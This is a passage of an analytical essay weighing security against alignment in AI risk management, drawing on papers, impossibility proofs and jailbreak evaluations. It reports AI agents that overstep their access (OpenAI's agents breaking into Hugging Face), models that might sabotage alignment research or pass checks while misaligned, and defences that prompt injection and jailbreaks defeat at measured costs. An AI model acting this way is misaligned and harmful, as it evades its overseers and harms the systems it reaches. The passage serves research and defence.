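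An access rule can also permit a harmful action. Suppose an office lets a purchasing agent spend up to £10,000 a month with approved suppliers, and the agent orders 400 chairs for a staff of 30. The agent has stayed within its permissions, so a system that checks only permissions would not flag the order.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives another example. A model is writing a secure chat program under instructions not to attack any software. It notices a previously unknown flaw in a widely used code library and works around it. The model has obeyed its instructions, but someone who reads the code and wonders about the odd workaround may discover the flaw.

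The security side can reply that a rule can be useful without expressing everything people want. "No payment above £500 without a signature" is easy to state and check, and it stops many bad payments without anyone having to foresee them. The office could also have the agent prepare orders that a person can cancel within a day.

The reply works well for harms that people can list. The argument is correct that, for other harms, someone must first work out what they want from the system. But writing that down is different from training a model to do it. A deployer could write a careful specification in the first week and use it to set permissions. The argument therefore supports writing a specification first, which both sides need, but doesn't settle what the developer should do next.

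### Access and judgement

Useful systems often need broad access. An assistant that can see only one email at a time can't arrange a trip, which may require access to the calendar, the company card and several websites. As the deployer grants more permissions, more depends on the model's judgement about how to use them.

People can't make up the difference by approving every action. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, one person would need almost 17 hours to check them all.

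Lack of trust also holds back AI research. In 2025 Anthropic's alignment researchers considered models that might soon do much of AI research, including alignment research. If these models are well aligned, later work becomes much easier. If they are inclined to sabotage it, developers either lose a great deal because they cannot trust their best tools, or trust them and miss the sabotage. This is a strong reason to want aligned models early, but it does not establish whether alignment should take priority over security.

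A security-minded deployer would answer that organisations can choose how much access to give an agent. If only one in 100 of the agent's 2,000 actions is hard to undo, a person can approve those 20 in 10 minutes. The agencies' 2026 guidance on agents also recommends that organisations start with low-risk tasks and widen access later.

Broad access also helps attackers, which is a harder problem for the case for putting alignment first. An assistant may use its permissions well every day until a prompt injection lets an attacker use all of them. Good judgement on ordinary inputs doesn't protect the owner unless it also holds up against inputs written to defeat it. The argument from access therefore supports working on the model itself, but much of that work has to improve worst-case robustness.

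### Alignment that has to hold in the worst case

Some alignment researchers never accepted the idea that alignment is about average behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is an influential early statement of their view. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of very advanced AI.

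In the dialogue, a computer security professional describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of these make the program misbehave, random testing at a billion inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may find one. She then says that the optimisation matters more than the attacker. Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never considered. An AI system that searches for ways to achieve a goal is such a process, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

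In the dialogue, a programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks them, for example by hiding the password file in a special part of the disk. A programmer with a *security mindset* tries to avoid assuming that nobody can read the file. The computer can store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that it can check a login against but can't turn back into the password. A thief who reads the file then still doesn't have the passwords.

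Yudkowsky applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He argued that developers should build such a system to stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, rather than guess how quickly it could improve itself overnight. More fundamentally, he thought nobody should build a system that searches for ways to hurt people and then rely on safeguards to make the search fail.

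This view puts alignment first in a demanding sense, because it relies mainly on what the system is trying to do and only secondarily on external restraints. Yet it has little in common with training a chatbot to do well on typical requests. The automatic stop resembles robust-by-design engineering, since it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the danger. A sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, also complicates the argument that money should go first to known security methods, because the builder of a very novel system may have to invent the good practice that someone building a simple internet service can look up.

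Christiano proposed a narrower worst-case requirement. In an earlier essay, he distinguished benign failures, in which a system handles a new situation incompetently, from malign failures, in which it competently pursues a goal nobody intended. He thought eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible, and concentrated on malign ones. He still considered worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible.

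*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which a researcher wrote with Christiano as mentor, uses a test of his that combines the two objectives. People can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and also does well on average. In the notation of the two formulas given earlier, the developer tries to solve

```
min over θ of  E ( L(θ, x) ),   with x drawn from D
subject to:    the model behaves acceptably on every x in A
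```

Here *A* contains every input the model could receive. Quality has to be good only on average, while acceptability has no exceptions.

How much security this provides depends on which failures count as unacceptable. Christiano's benign failures include some that serve an outside attacker, so a jailbroken chatbot that helps a criminal could be one of the failures he was willing to tolerate. A developer who achieved everything Christiano asked for would still need to deal with jailbreaks and stolen weights.

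Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, defines alignment as keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values "under worst-case, adversarial, and distribution-shift conditions". This definition covers attackers as well as changes in the kind of inputs a model receives (distribution shift). Navaie points out that a 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, but that the other 0.1% could include the catastrophe. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a figure Navaie offers only as an analogy because alignment has no comparable failure statistics.

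Published research often falls short of this definition. In Navaie's pilot sample of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its main claim. Only one person judged the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share that report worst cases could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Still, the result helps explain why critics such as Qi and colleagues describe alignment as average-case work, while some alignment theorists insist that it is worst-case work.

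Others think the worst-case standard goes too far. *Extreme Security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people discussing alignment treat an engineering problem as a security problem. It says that whenever someone proposes a way of overseeing an AI, someone else describes a mind that would defeat it, as if a supervillain had designed the AI to pass every check. According to the post, developers partly choose what they build, so anyone who claims that a check will fail should explain why training would produce a mind that could defeat it.

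One commenter answered that training works by generating many possibilities and filtering out the bad ones. The filter lets through aligned models and misaligned ones that happen to pass every check, so the result depends on which kind is rarer. Suppose training has a one in 1,000 chance of producing an aligned model and a one in 10,000 chance of producing a misaligned one that passes, and the checks reject everything else. About 91% of the models that pass will be aligned. If the two chances are swapped, about 9% will be.

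Nobody knows how likely the dangerous kind of model is. The post is right that a critic should give some reason to expect one, but such a model could arise without any designer intending it, as the commenter points out.

### A target that moves

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, raises a different objection. Developers must know what behaviour they intend before they can prioritise it, and Großmann argues that human values and intentions are not a stable target.

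People disagree about values, and even a single person's behaviour is incomplete evidence of what that person wants. Judging systems only by their results doesn't avoid this difficulty, because almost any bad result can then count as misalignment afterwards. People therefore have to set the alignment target in advance. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time, but if Transformers later did severe harm, a judge who looked only at consequences would have to call it misaligned.

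The target can also change after deployment, partly because of the AI itself. If people talk to AI systems every day, they may gradually become more willing to let the systems act independently. The systems will then have changed the standard by which people judge them. Großmann calls this *performative target shift*.

One answer, which Großmann credits to Gabriel and Keeling, is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but says the problem then becomes how to define a fair process. That is true, but courts and legislatures face the same problem and still produce usable rules.

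The objection is strongest against an aim as broad as "human values". Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, such as an approved list of actions, and can meet them under restricted conditions. Staying within an authorised scope, as OpenAI claims Astra does, is closer to this kind of target. Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee a system will meet even a well-defined target in open-ended use, and adds that rare failures accumulate when millions of people use a system.

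Finally, Großmann argues that even models that individually meet their alignment targets can behave badly as a group. Großmann cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which groups of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

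Aligning each model may not be enough when many people and machines act together. Many public bodies can cope with objections and applications only because writing one takes effort. If thousands of people each ask an assistant to draft a filing, they may overwhelm the office even if every assistant does exactly what its user wants. Großmann concludes that developers would have to establish alignment again at each level, from the single model to the group and then to society.

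Großmann wants more money to go now into reducing harm and making institutions resilient, without waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come. This weakens the case for any alignment-first approach that would postpone other measures until the model is aligned. It does not support putting security first either, because the assistants that swamp the office do so without being attacked. Großmann does not advise developers to stop working on the model's behaviour, because alignment "remains an important form of risk control".

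## The case against any fixed order

Those who reject a fixed order argue that whether security or alignment should come first depends on the harm in question and how it comes about. A developer worried about wrong drug doses may need different priorities from one worried about stolen money, even if both use the same model. This view doesn't imply that security and alignment matter equally.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set priorities this way in the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. For chatbots that reinforce a vulnerable user's harmful beliefs, their priorities include better ways to specify and check the model's behaviour, and cautious trials before wide release. For AI agents, they include confinement to controlled environments and defences against prompt injection. Some of their measures against biological weapons,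 such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, involve no AI model. These harms would be hard to fit into a single ranking, because a chatbot can encourage a user's delusion without anyone attacking it, and training a chatbot better does not stop a laboratory from filling a dangerous order.

### Security as a precondition

Qi and colleagues conclude that risk management needs both security and alignment, but they accept much of the security-first argument. They describe a chain of events in which an attacker compromises some property of a system, the system then behaves abnormally, and people outside it come to harm. This safety harm begins with a security failure, so they conclude that security is often a precondition of safety.

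Qi and colleagues' main example is malicious use. Training a model to refuse is enough to stop someone who asks plainly and gives up, but not someone who keeps trying jailbreaks. The company therefore has to defend the refusal against such attacks, which is separate work from teaching the model what to refuse. The difference between these two users also affects testing. Early red-teaming of language models, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, seldom included the attacks that security researchers commonly study. Qi and colleagues want testers to state which adversary they have in mind.

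They also searched a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. A word count is weak evidence of neglect, because a company can discuss attacks under the heading of safety. But Qi and colleagues add that such reports seldom systematically discussed how vulnerable the models were to attack.

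The precondition applies only to harms that start with an attacker, so it does not cover ordinary errors, such as a badly trained medical chatbot recommending the wrong dose.

### When the two objectives conflict

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in AI-generated text or images that software can detect. It helps people recognise machine-made material and works reasonably well when nobody tries to remove it, but making it withstand an attacker is much harder. For any watermarked text, there is in theory another text with the same meaning and no watermark, and an attacker who knows enough about the system can produce it. Qi and colleagues note that perfectly secure detection may be impossible.

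A strict security-first rule would give a developer no reason to adopt a watermark that attackers can remove. Qi and colleagues think such a watermark is still worth having for ordinary cases, provided nobody relies on it to catch forgers. They complain that policymakers write rules suited to labelling honest material and then expect those rules to prevent deliberate deception as well.

With watermarks, a developer can improve the average case even if the worst case stays bad. But with adversarial training, improving one makes the other worse. The same happens with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common verdict. Qi and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding by Moayeri and colleagues that making a model more robust to attack can make it less robust to natural changes in its inputs. For example, a scan reader that resists tampered images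 but misreads more genuine ones could be more secure but less safe.

If both objectives cannot be maximized together, someone has to decide how much ordinary performance to give up. Qi and colleagues make one firm exception for catastrophic failures, where they want robust security in place so that the harm stays bounded even in the worst case. For that class of harm, their position is close to the security-first order.

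### What robustness is worth

In most businesses the worst case is less severe, and a manager can compare the price of robustness with its benefit. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most real-world applications may not immediately need a model that resists attack. The paper's 2023 preprint gives a simple way to work out when such a model is worthwhile.

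Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of its inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. Making the model robust then adds errors on a share *z*(1 − *p*) of inputs and removes errors on a share *p*(*A* − *z*). If all errors cost the same, the change breaks even when

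```
z × (1 − p) = p × (A − z),   which simplifies to   z = A × p
```

Raff and colleagues consider a model that is 95% accurate and receives one attack in every 100 inputs. A robust version is worth having only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%. This threshold doesn't account for the computing needed to train the robust model, which they estimate at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount.

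The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. A borrower who got a loan by mistake may repay it or be taken to court, but a fraudster may have moved the money to a country that will not help recover it. If a successful attack costs 10 times as much as an ordinary error, the same calculation allows the robust model to lose about 8.7 percentage points of accuracy, and if it costs 100 times as much, about 48 points.

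Even then, changing the system around the model may be cheaper than making the model robust. Raff and colleagues describe a fraud against a government tax office in China, which used facial recognition to validate invoices. Thieves stole photographs, animated them with deepfakes and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have people register in person and receive a cryptographic key, rather than train a model that is harder to fool. A forged face alone would then not be enough to commit the fraud. They also suggest retraining often enough that an attack soon stops working, and attaching a digital signature to each training example so that later tampering can be detected.

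These measures are not always enough. The antivirus company Cylance sold its product to home users, so anyone could take a copy apart. Researchers found the material that the product used to recognise harmless files and inserted it into malicious ones, which the product then failed to detect. Raff and colleagues regard robust machine learning as one of the few workable remedies in such cases. They also say that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others should make robustness a primary concern.

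The paper is a better guide to narrow systems than to AI agents. Its eight case studies cover systems such as spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition. Requiring customers to sign up does little against prompt injection. Least privilege would still help and, like a sign-up requirement, it changes the system around the model.

Raff and colleagues expect priorities to change over time. As a company closes the easier routes of attack, the model itself eventually becomes the easiest target. Even if a company is right to postpone robustness this year, that may no longer be true in three years.

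### Where the next dollar does most

Kapoor and Narayanan apply similar reasoning to AI agents in their September 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology. They divide protective measures into alignment, which changes the model, and control, which acts from outside it. They argue that alignment helps prevent harmful actions but is not sufficient, and that additional investment would probably do more good in control.

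Kapoor and Narayanan want more investment in control for two reasons. AI companies talk about having several layers of defence, but alignment has received by far the most attention and investment. Companies also left known control methods unused, including some that Kapoor and Narayanan think would have kept OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. The money they propose would go to research into controlling more capable agents, to turning existing research into usable tools, and to organisational changes to make sure that staff use them. Kapoor and Narayanan also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

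Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. This supports spending on adoption, but it is weaker evidence about the relative value of control and alignment, because learning that a neglected safeguard would have stopped an incident does not show what the same spending on alignment would have achieved.

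A claim about where the next dollar should go is also different from a fixed order, because the best use of money may move back to alignment if control catches up. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, rejects the idea that control without alignment is sufficient to mitigate risk. It attributes this idea to an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan. A person could agree that control is not sufficient on its own and still think it is more neglected than alignment today.

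Kapoor and Narayanan write that neither alignment nor control helps against malicious users, so society also needs defences further downstream, such as better protection for the software that attackers target. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar had already made this argument about alignment in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. Qi and colleagues, including Narayanan, put more weight on defending the model's refusals. The two views are easier to reconcile if "malicious users" means skilled and determined ones. A model that usually refuses can still stop a casual wrongdoer, but it can't stop someone who downloads another model and strips out its safeguards.

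### An invented budget

An invented example shows how the priority can change with the circumstances. A company loses $1.0 million a year to accidents involving its AI system and $0.6 million to attacks. It can afford one project this year. Alignment work would cut accident losses by 50% and attack losses by 10%. Security work of equal price would cut accident losses by 5% and attack losses by 70%. The annual savings are

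```
alignment:  0.50 × $1.0m  +  0.10 × $0.6m  =  $0.56m
security:   0.05 × $1.0m  +  0.70 × $0.6m  =  $0.47m
```

Alignment comes first by $90,000. But each extra dollar of attack losses adds 10 cents to alignment's savings and 70 cents to security's. Security therefore comes first once attacks cost more than $750,000 a year, even though neither project has become better or worse.

The order can also flip at the original costs. Suppose intruders sometimes replace the aligned model or strip out its training, so that breaches remove 20% of alignment's benefit on average. Alignment then saves only $0.448 million, less than security's $0.47 million. Under the strongest form of the precondition argument, all of alignment's benefit would disappear without security, so the share lost would be 100% and security would always come first. If only part of the benefit is lost, security comes first in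 this example when that part exceeds about 16%.

A small chance of a very large loss can outweigh everything else. A one in 1,000 chance each year of a $500 million loss adds an average loss of $0.5 million a year. This example assumes that each project reduces that loss by the same percentage as other losses of its kind.

| Invented case | Alignment saves | Security saves |
|---|---|---|
| Original costs | $0.56m | $0.47m |
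| Attacks cost $0.9m instead of $0.6m | $0.59m | $0.68m |
| Breaches void 20% of alignment's benefit | $0.448m | $0.47m |
| Original costs plus a possible $500m attack | $0.61m | $0.82m |
| Original costs plus a possible $500m accident | $0.81m | $0.495m |

A possible catastrophe raises the value of whichever project is better at preventing it, so people who expect the worst harm to come from an attacker will rank the projects differently from people who expect it to come from the model's own mistakes. The ranking depends just as much on the catastrophe's probability. Alignment ranks first unless the chance of the $500 million attack exceeds three in 10,000, and no company has enough years of experience to tell whether that chance is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The average loss also understates the danger to a company that a $500 million loss would bankrupt.

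### If the money covers only one project

Critics can complain that "do both" doesn't help a manager who can pay for only one thing. This is a fair criticism of Qi and colleagues, who ask decision-makers to consider both security and safety but offer no method for dividing a budget between them. Bengio and colleagues give priorities for each kind of harm but don't say how a funder should choose between, say, cyberattacks and harm to children.

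The manager can decide what to buy next by comparing savings, and the answer can change after each purchase. In the example, the company buys alignment first, which leaves accident losses of $0.5 million and attack losses of $0.54 million. Security would now save about $0.40 million, and another round of alignment would save about $0.30 million if it worked as well as the last, so the company should buy security next. After that, alignment is the better purchase again, with savings of about $0.25 million against $0.14 million. A company that finished one kind of work before starting the other, in either order, would save less for the same money.

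The comparison must also account for safeguards that fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that every alignment technique has conditions under which it may fail, and ask whether different techniques share them. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail only 1% of the time. If both fail in the same situations, they fail together 10% of the time and the second adds nothing. A company that already has one alignment method may therefore gain more from a spending limit than from another method with similar weaknesses, even if that method looks better on its own.

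### Estimating what attackers will do

The other objection concerns the $0.6 million. A calculation that starts from last year's attack losses may be worthless because, as Qi and colleagues themselves say, past failures are a poor guide to an opponent who adapts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns more broadly that historical data are scarce for rare and severe risks. It adds that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources, as the invented budget does.

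A fixed order has the same difficulty. Someone who always funds security first is in effect assuming that the expected losses from attacks always exceed the break-even point. This assumption is harder to criticise than an explicit estimate only because nobody has written down the figure.

The manager also may not need a precise figure. If the company's experts estimate next year's attack losses at $2 million to $20 million, security comes first throughout the range. If they estimate $0.3 million to $3 million, the manager at least knows that the estimate does not determine which priority should come first.

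Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of a model's decisions, which puts a probable upper limit on the share that are attacks. If auditors examine 3,000 decisions and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that the share was below about 0.1%, provided they would have recognised an attack. But this limit applies only to the period they sampled, and attacks could begin later.

Adaptation can also weaken the case for security, because attackers may find a way around a new defence. If security work then cuts attack losses by 50% instead of 70%, attacks have to cost more than $1.125 million a year, rather than $0.75 million, before security comes first. Adaptation is a better argument for defences that leave attackers few ways around them than for security spending in general.

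The objection is hardest to answer for severe harms with no useful record. One approach is to study the attacker's costs instead of the frequency of attacks. Ziosi and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues that identifies the hardest steps in an attack and estimates how much AI reduces their cost. A defender can use such estimates to prepare before the first attack, but only if somebody has thought of the route.

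Another approach is to cap the loss, as transfer limits did in the earlier bank example, and then use ordinary estimates for the remaining risk. Many harms have no such cap. Ziosi and colleagues also found no settled view on whether one unacceptable risk should make a system unacceptable if its other risks are low.

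## Whether a model can be made to withstand attack

Putting security first makes sense only if spending can achieve it. Spending can largely secure servers and files, but researchers disagree about whether any amount of training and filtering can make a model withstand hostile inputs. Some have looked for a mathematical proof that nothing can make a model withstand them. Others attack existing defences and record how long they last.

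### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed why making a behaviour rare may not stop an attacker from producing it. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

```
P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)
```

Here α (alpha) is the share of the badly behaved source, which alignment training makes small. A prompt *s* changes the mixture. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the continuation comes from the bad source become

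```
odds after s = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(s) / P_good(s)
```

Suppose α is one in a million, and the attacker writes sentences that are each twice as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. After 20 such sentences the two sources are about equally likely, because 2 to the power of 20 is about a million. If better training cuts α a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker needs only about 10 more sentences.

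The argument assumes that the bad source keeps some share of the mixture, that sentences can distinguish the two sources, and that the prompt can be long enough. It doesn't show that an attacker can easily find the right sentences, or that a prompt can bring out behaviour whose share is exactly zero. It also doesn't cover filters and limits outside the model. But if the assumptions hold, a large improvement in average behaviour gives only a small improvement in the worst case.

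### A theorem about guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues more broadly that no finite set of guardrails can enforce a policy against harmful prompts. Guardrails here include everything from cleaning the training data to filters, trained refusals and monitoring. Apostol Vassilev, who works at NIST, was also first author on the taxonomy of attacks described earlier. The journal version of his paper appeared in May 2026, and NIST presented it as a mathematical proof that some prompt will always get past an AI system's rules.

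The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that a consistent, finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin that concerns the length of computer programs. In the preprint, the argument runs:

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text.
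2. Choose a number *n*. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many blocked prompts, it is true that no program that short outputs them.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this about a particular prompt. A search program could then go through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it.
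4. The search program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it contains only the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If *n* is a million, that is 20 bits.
5. For large *n*, a program shorter than *n* bits would therefore output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the statement, even though it is true.

Vassilev assumes that prompts can be of any length, that computing power is unlimited and that the AI system reasons by computation.

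The checker cannot prove a statement about how short a program could output the prompt, but a filter doesn't need to know that to decide whether the prompt is harmful. The proof also deals only with prompts that the policy blocks by definition. A filter that accepts 50 harmless questions and rejects everything else is finite and lets no harmful prompt through. A chatbot with this filter would have little use, but the proof doesn't require it to be useful.

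Vassilev's conclusion that some prompt will always get through also relies on the premise that no finite set of rules can separate harmful requests from harmless ones while leaving the system useful. He supports this informally by pointing out how ambiguous language is. For example, a question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. The argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem.

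Real models limit the length of a prompt, so Vassilev offers a second theorem for finite sets of prompts. It has the same gap as the first, and another. If *n* is large enough, every prompt in a finite set has a program that short, so the statement is false and failing to prove it is not a weakness in a checker. Vassilev's practical point is stronger, since nobody has the resources to test every prompt that fits in a modern model's input.

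NIST reports that Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. This advice doesn't depend on the proof, because it is sensible as long as nobody knows how to build a perfect filter, even if one is possible.

### Filters and formal checks

Ball and colleagues, whose results Großmann summarises, constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also described settings in which filtering the output is infeasible. Their proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve and that the filter has much less computing power than the model. In effect, an attacker can send a request that the model can decode but the filter can't.

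The result counts against guarding a very capable model with a cheap external filter, which gives some support to people who want the model itself to have good judgement. It doesn't show that every deployed model has this weakness, or that a filter as powerful as the model would fail. A developer could run such a filter and accept the expense.

A developer could instead try to verify that no input makes the system misbehave. Großmann cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that such verification is NP-complete even for simple properties of a common type of neural network. Roughly, this means the running time of every known method explodes on the hardest cases. For systems that can run any program, a 2026 paper by Agarwal found the general problem undecidable, so no procedure can give the right answer every time.

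Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete. Anyone who has an unsafe input can quickly demonstrate the failure, but showing that none exists may require checking every possible input. A system that takes 300 yes-or-no values has about 2 × 10^90 possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yao assumes that the system can implement any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, and counts it as safe only if no input leads to catastrophe.

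These results concern the hardest cases, and a developer can choose to build a system that is easier to verify. Sudoku is NP-complete when the grid can be any size, but people routinely solve the small puzzles printed in newspapers. Similarly, a component that can only approve or reject payments below £50 may be easy to verify even if a general language model is not. One of Yao's three suggested ways forward is to limit what a system can do so that people can still check it.

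Yao also makes bolder claims that deserve more caution. He argues that safe policies make up a vanishingly small share of all possible ones, and that no AI system can be "safety-critical" in the engineer's sense. But developers don't choose models at random, so they could still find safe ones, just as people write sentences even though nearly every possible string of letters is gibberish. The paper is a preprint by one author, and a computer check of its main theorems was unfinished when it appeared.

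The sounder results are a problem for both orders of priority. A supporter of security first can use them to argue that trained good behaviour does not protect against an attacker. But a model that resists every attack would also have to behave acceptably on every input, which is the same condition that Christiano placed on an aligned model. A security-first programme cannot depend on such a model if nobody can build or recognise it. The proofs do not rule out restricting what a model can do, for example by removing an assistant's ability to send email.

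### Attackers who know the defence

The proofs concern what some attacker could do in principle. A developer also needs to know how well the available defences work in practice, and for several years published evaluations overstated this. Researchers often tested a new defence on a fixed collection of old attacks that had not been designed to defeat it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some defences added warnings to the model's instructions or retrained the model on examples of attacks. Others used a separate filter, or a hidden test whose details the attacker was not supposed to know. For each defence, the team chose the method they thought most likely to succeed. These methods included automated searches and models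 that learned to write better attacks through trial and error. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported success rates close to zero. Two defences that reworded the instructions let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard collection but more than 95% of the adapted ones. Against one retrained model, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the best of the four filters tested, missed 71% of attacks. Against MELON, a defence that used a hidden test, attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about the test and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked.

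People were still better attackers than machines. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A pooled figure can be high even when each person rarely succeeds. If each of 500 people independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 99%. But the pooled figure is the right one for a public service, which has to withstand everyone who tries to attack it.

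Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken rather than how hard it was. They also used different tests for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They mostly attacked one defence at a time, although they report that combining several filters didn't stop them. A company that also watches for suspicious accounts might do better.

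Nasr and colleagues don't conclude that defence is pointless, because filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers, and image classifiers have gained some real robustness when developers generated new attacks throughout training. They want people who propose a defence to first try as hard as they can to break it. If those attempts fail, that is evidence that the defence is strong, but it doesn't prove it.

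### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards on complete commercial systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but that some had become much harder to break into. For certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed for a jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

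Xander Davies, who leads an AISI team that attacks models, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time needed to break a model had risen from about 10 minutes to 7 hours. On a single model, it took about 5 hours to get help with a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Models with publicly available weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

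Davies also found that models' general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. He attributed the gains to effort and investment, such as training for robustness and adding separate classifiers to detect harmful exchanges. Waiting for more intelligent models to become secure on their own may therefore take a long time. This is a reason to fund security work deliberately, but it doesn't show that security should be funded first.

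UK AISI has continued to break newer systems. In February 2026 it announced an automated way to produce jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

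### A price for breaking a model

If every system eventually breaks, measuring how many hours or dollars an attack takes is much more useful than calling one system "secure" and another "broken". It distinguishes a model that an amateur can jailbreak from one that takes an expert a week.

FAR.AI published such prices in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from four companies on requests for help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. They made 1,000 random combinations of these, and an experienced attacker put together another 500.

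The team first tried each combination on a few requests, then tested the promising ones on all 72 requests in the relevant field. They called a jailbreak *universal* if it worked on at least 75% of a field's requests, which would let an attacker use it repeatedly.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
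|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

In its simplest form, the expected cost of a successful jailbreak is the price of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Grok's 63 successes in 1,000 attempts are about one in every 16, so an expected cost of $58 corresponds to a little under $4 an attempt. The team's formula also corrects for jailbreaks that are nearly the same. If no attempt succeeds, the result is only a lower limit on the expected cost.

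Automated graders classified answers as harmful or safe, and agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample of 600. They wrongly flagged about 2% of the answers that people had judged safe but missed nearly a quarter of the real jailbreaks, so the jailbreak counts are more likely to be too low than too high. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether its instructions would work.

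The difference between the pairs of models is too large for grading errors to explain. It also appears avoidable, since Timm and colleagues say that the defences needed to stop these attacks are public and already in use at other companies. They add that the strongest systems followed more than a year of work on several layers of defence. This is good evidence that spending on security can make models more resistant to common attacks.

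The result is weaker evidence about the two models that resisted every attempt. When 1,000 random attempts produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them might work. The team also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore warns that the result is not a certificate of safety.

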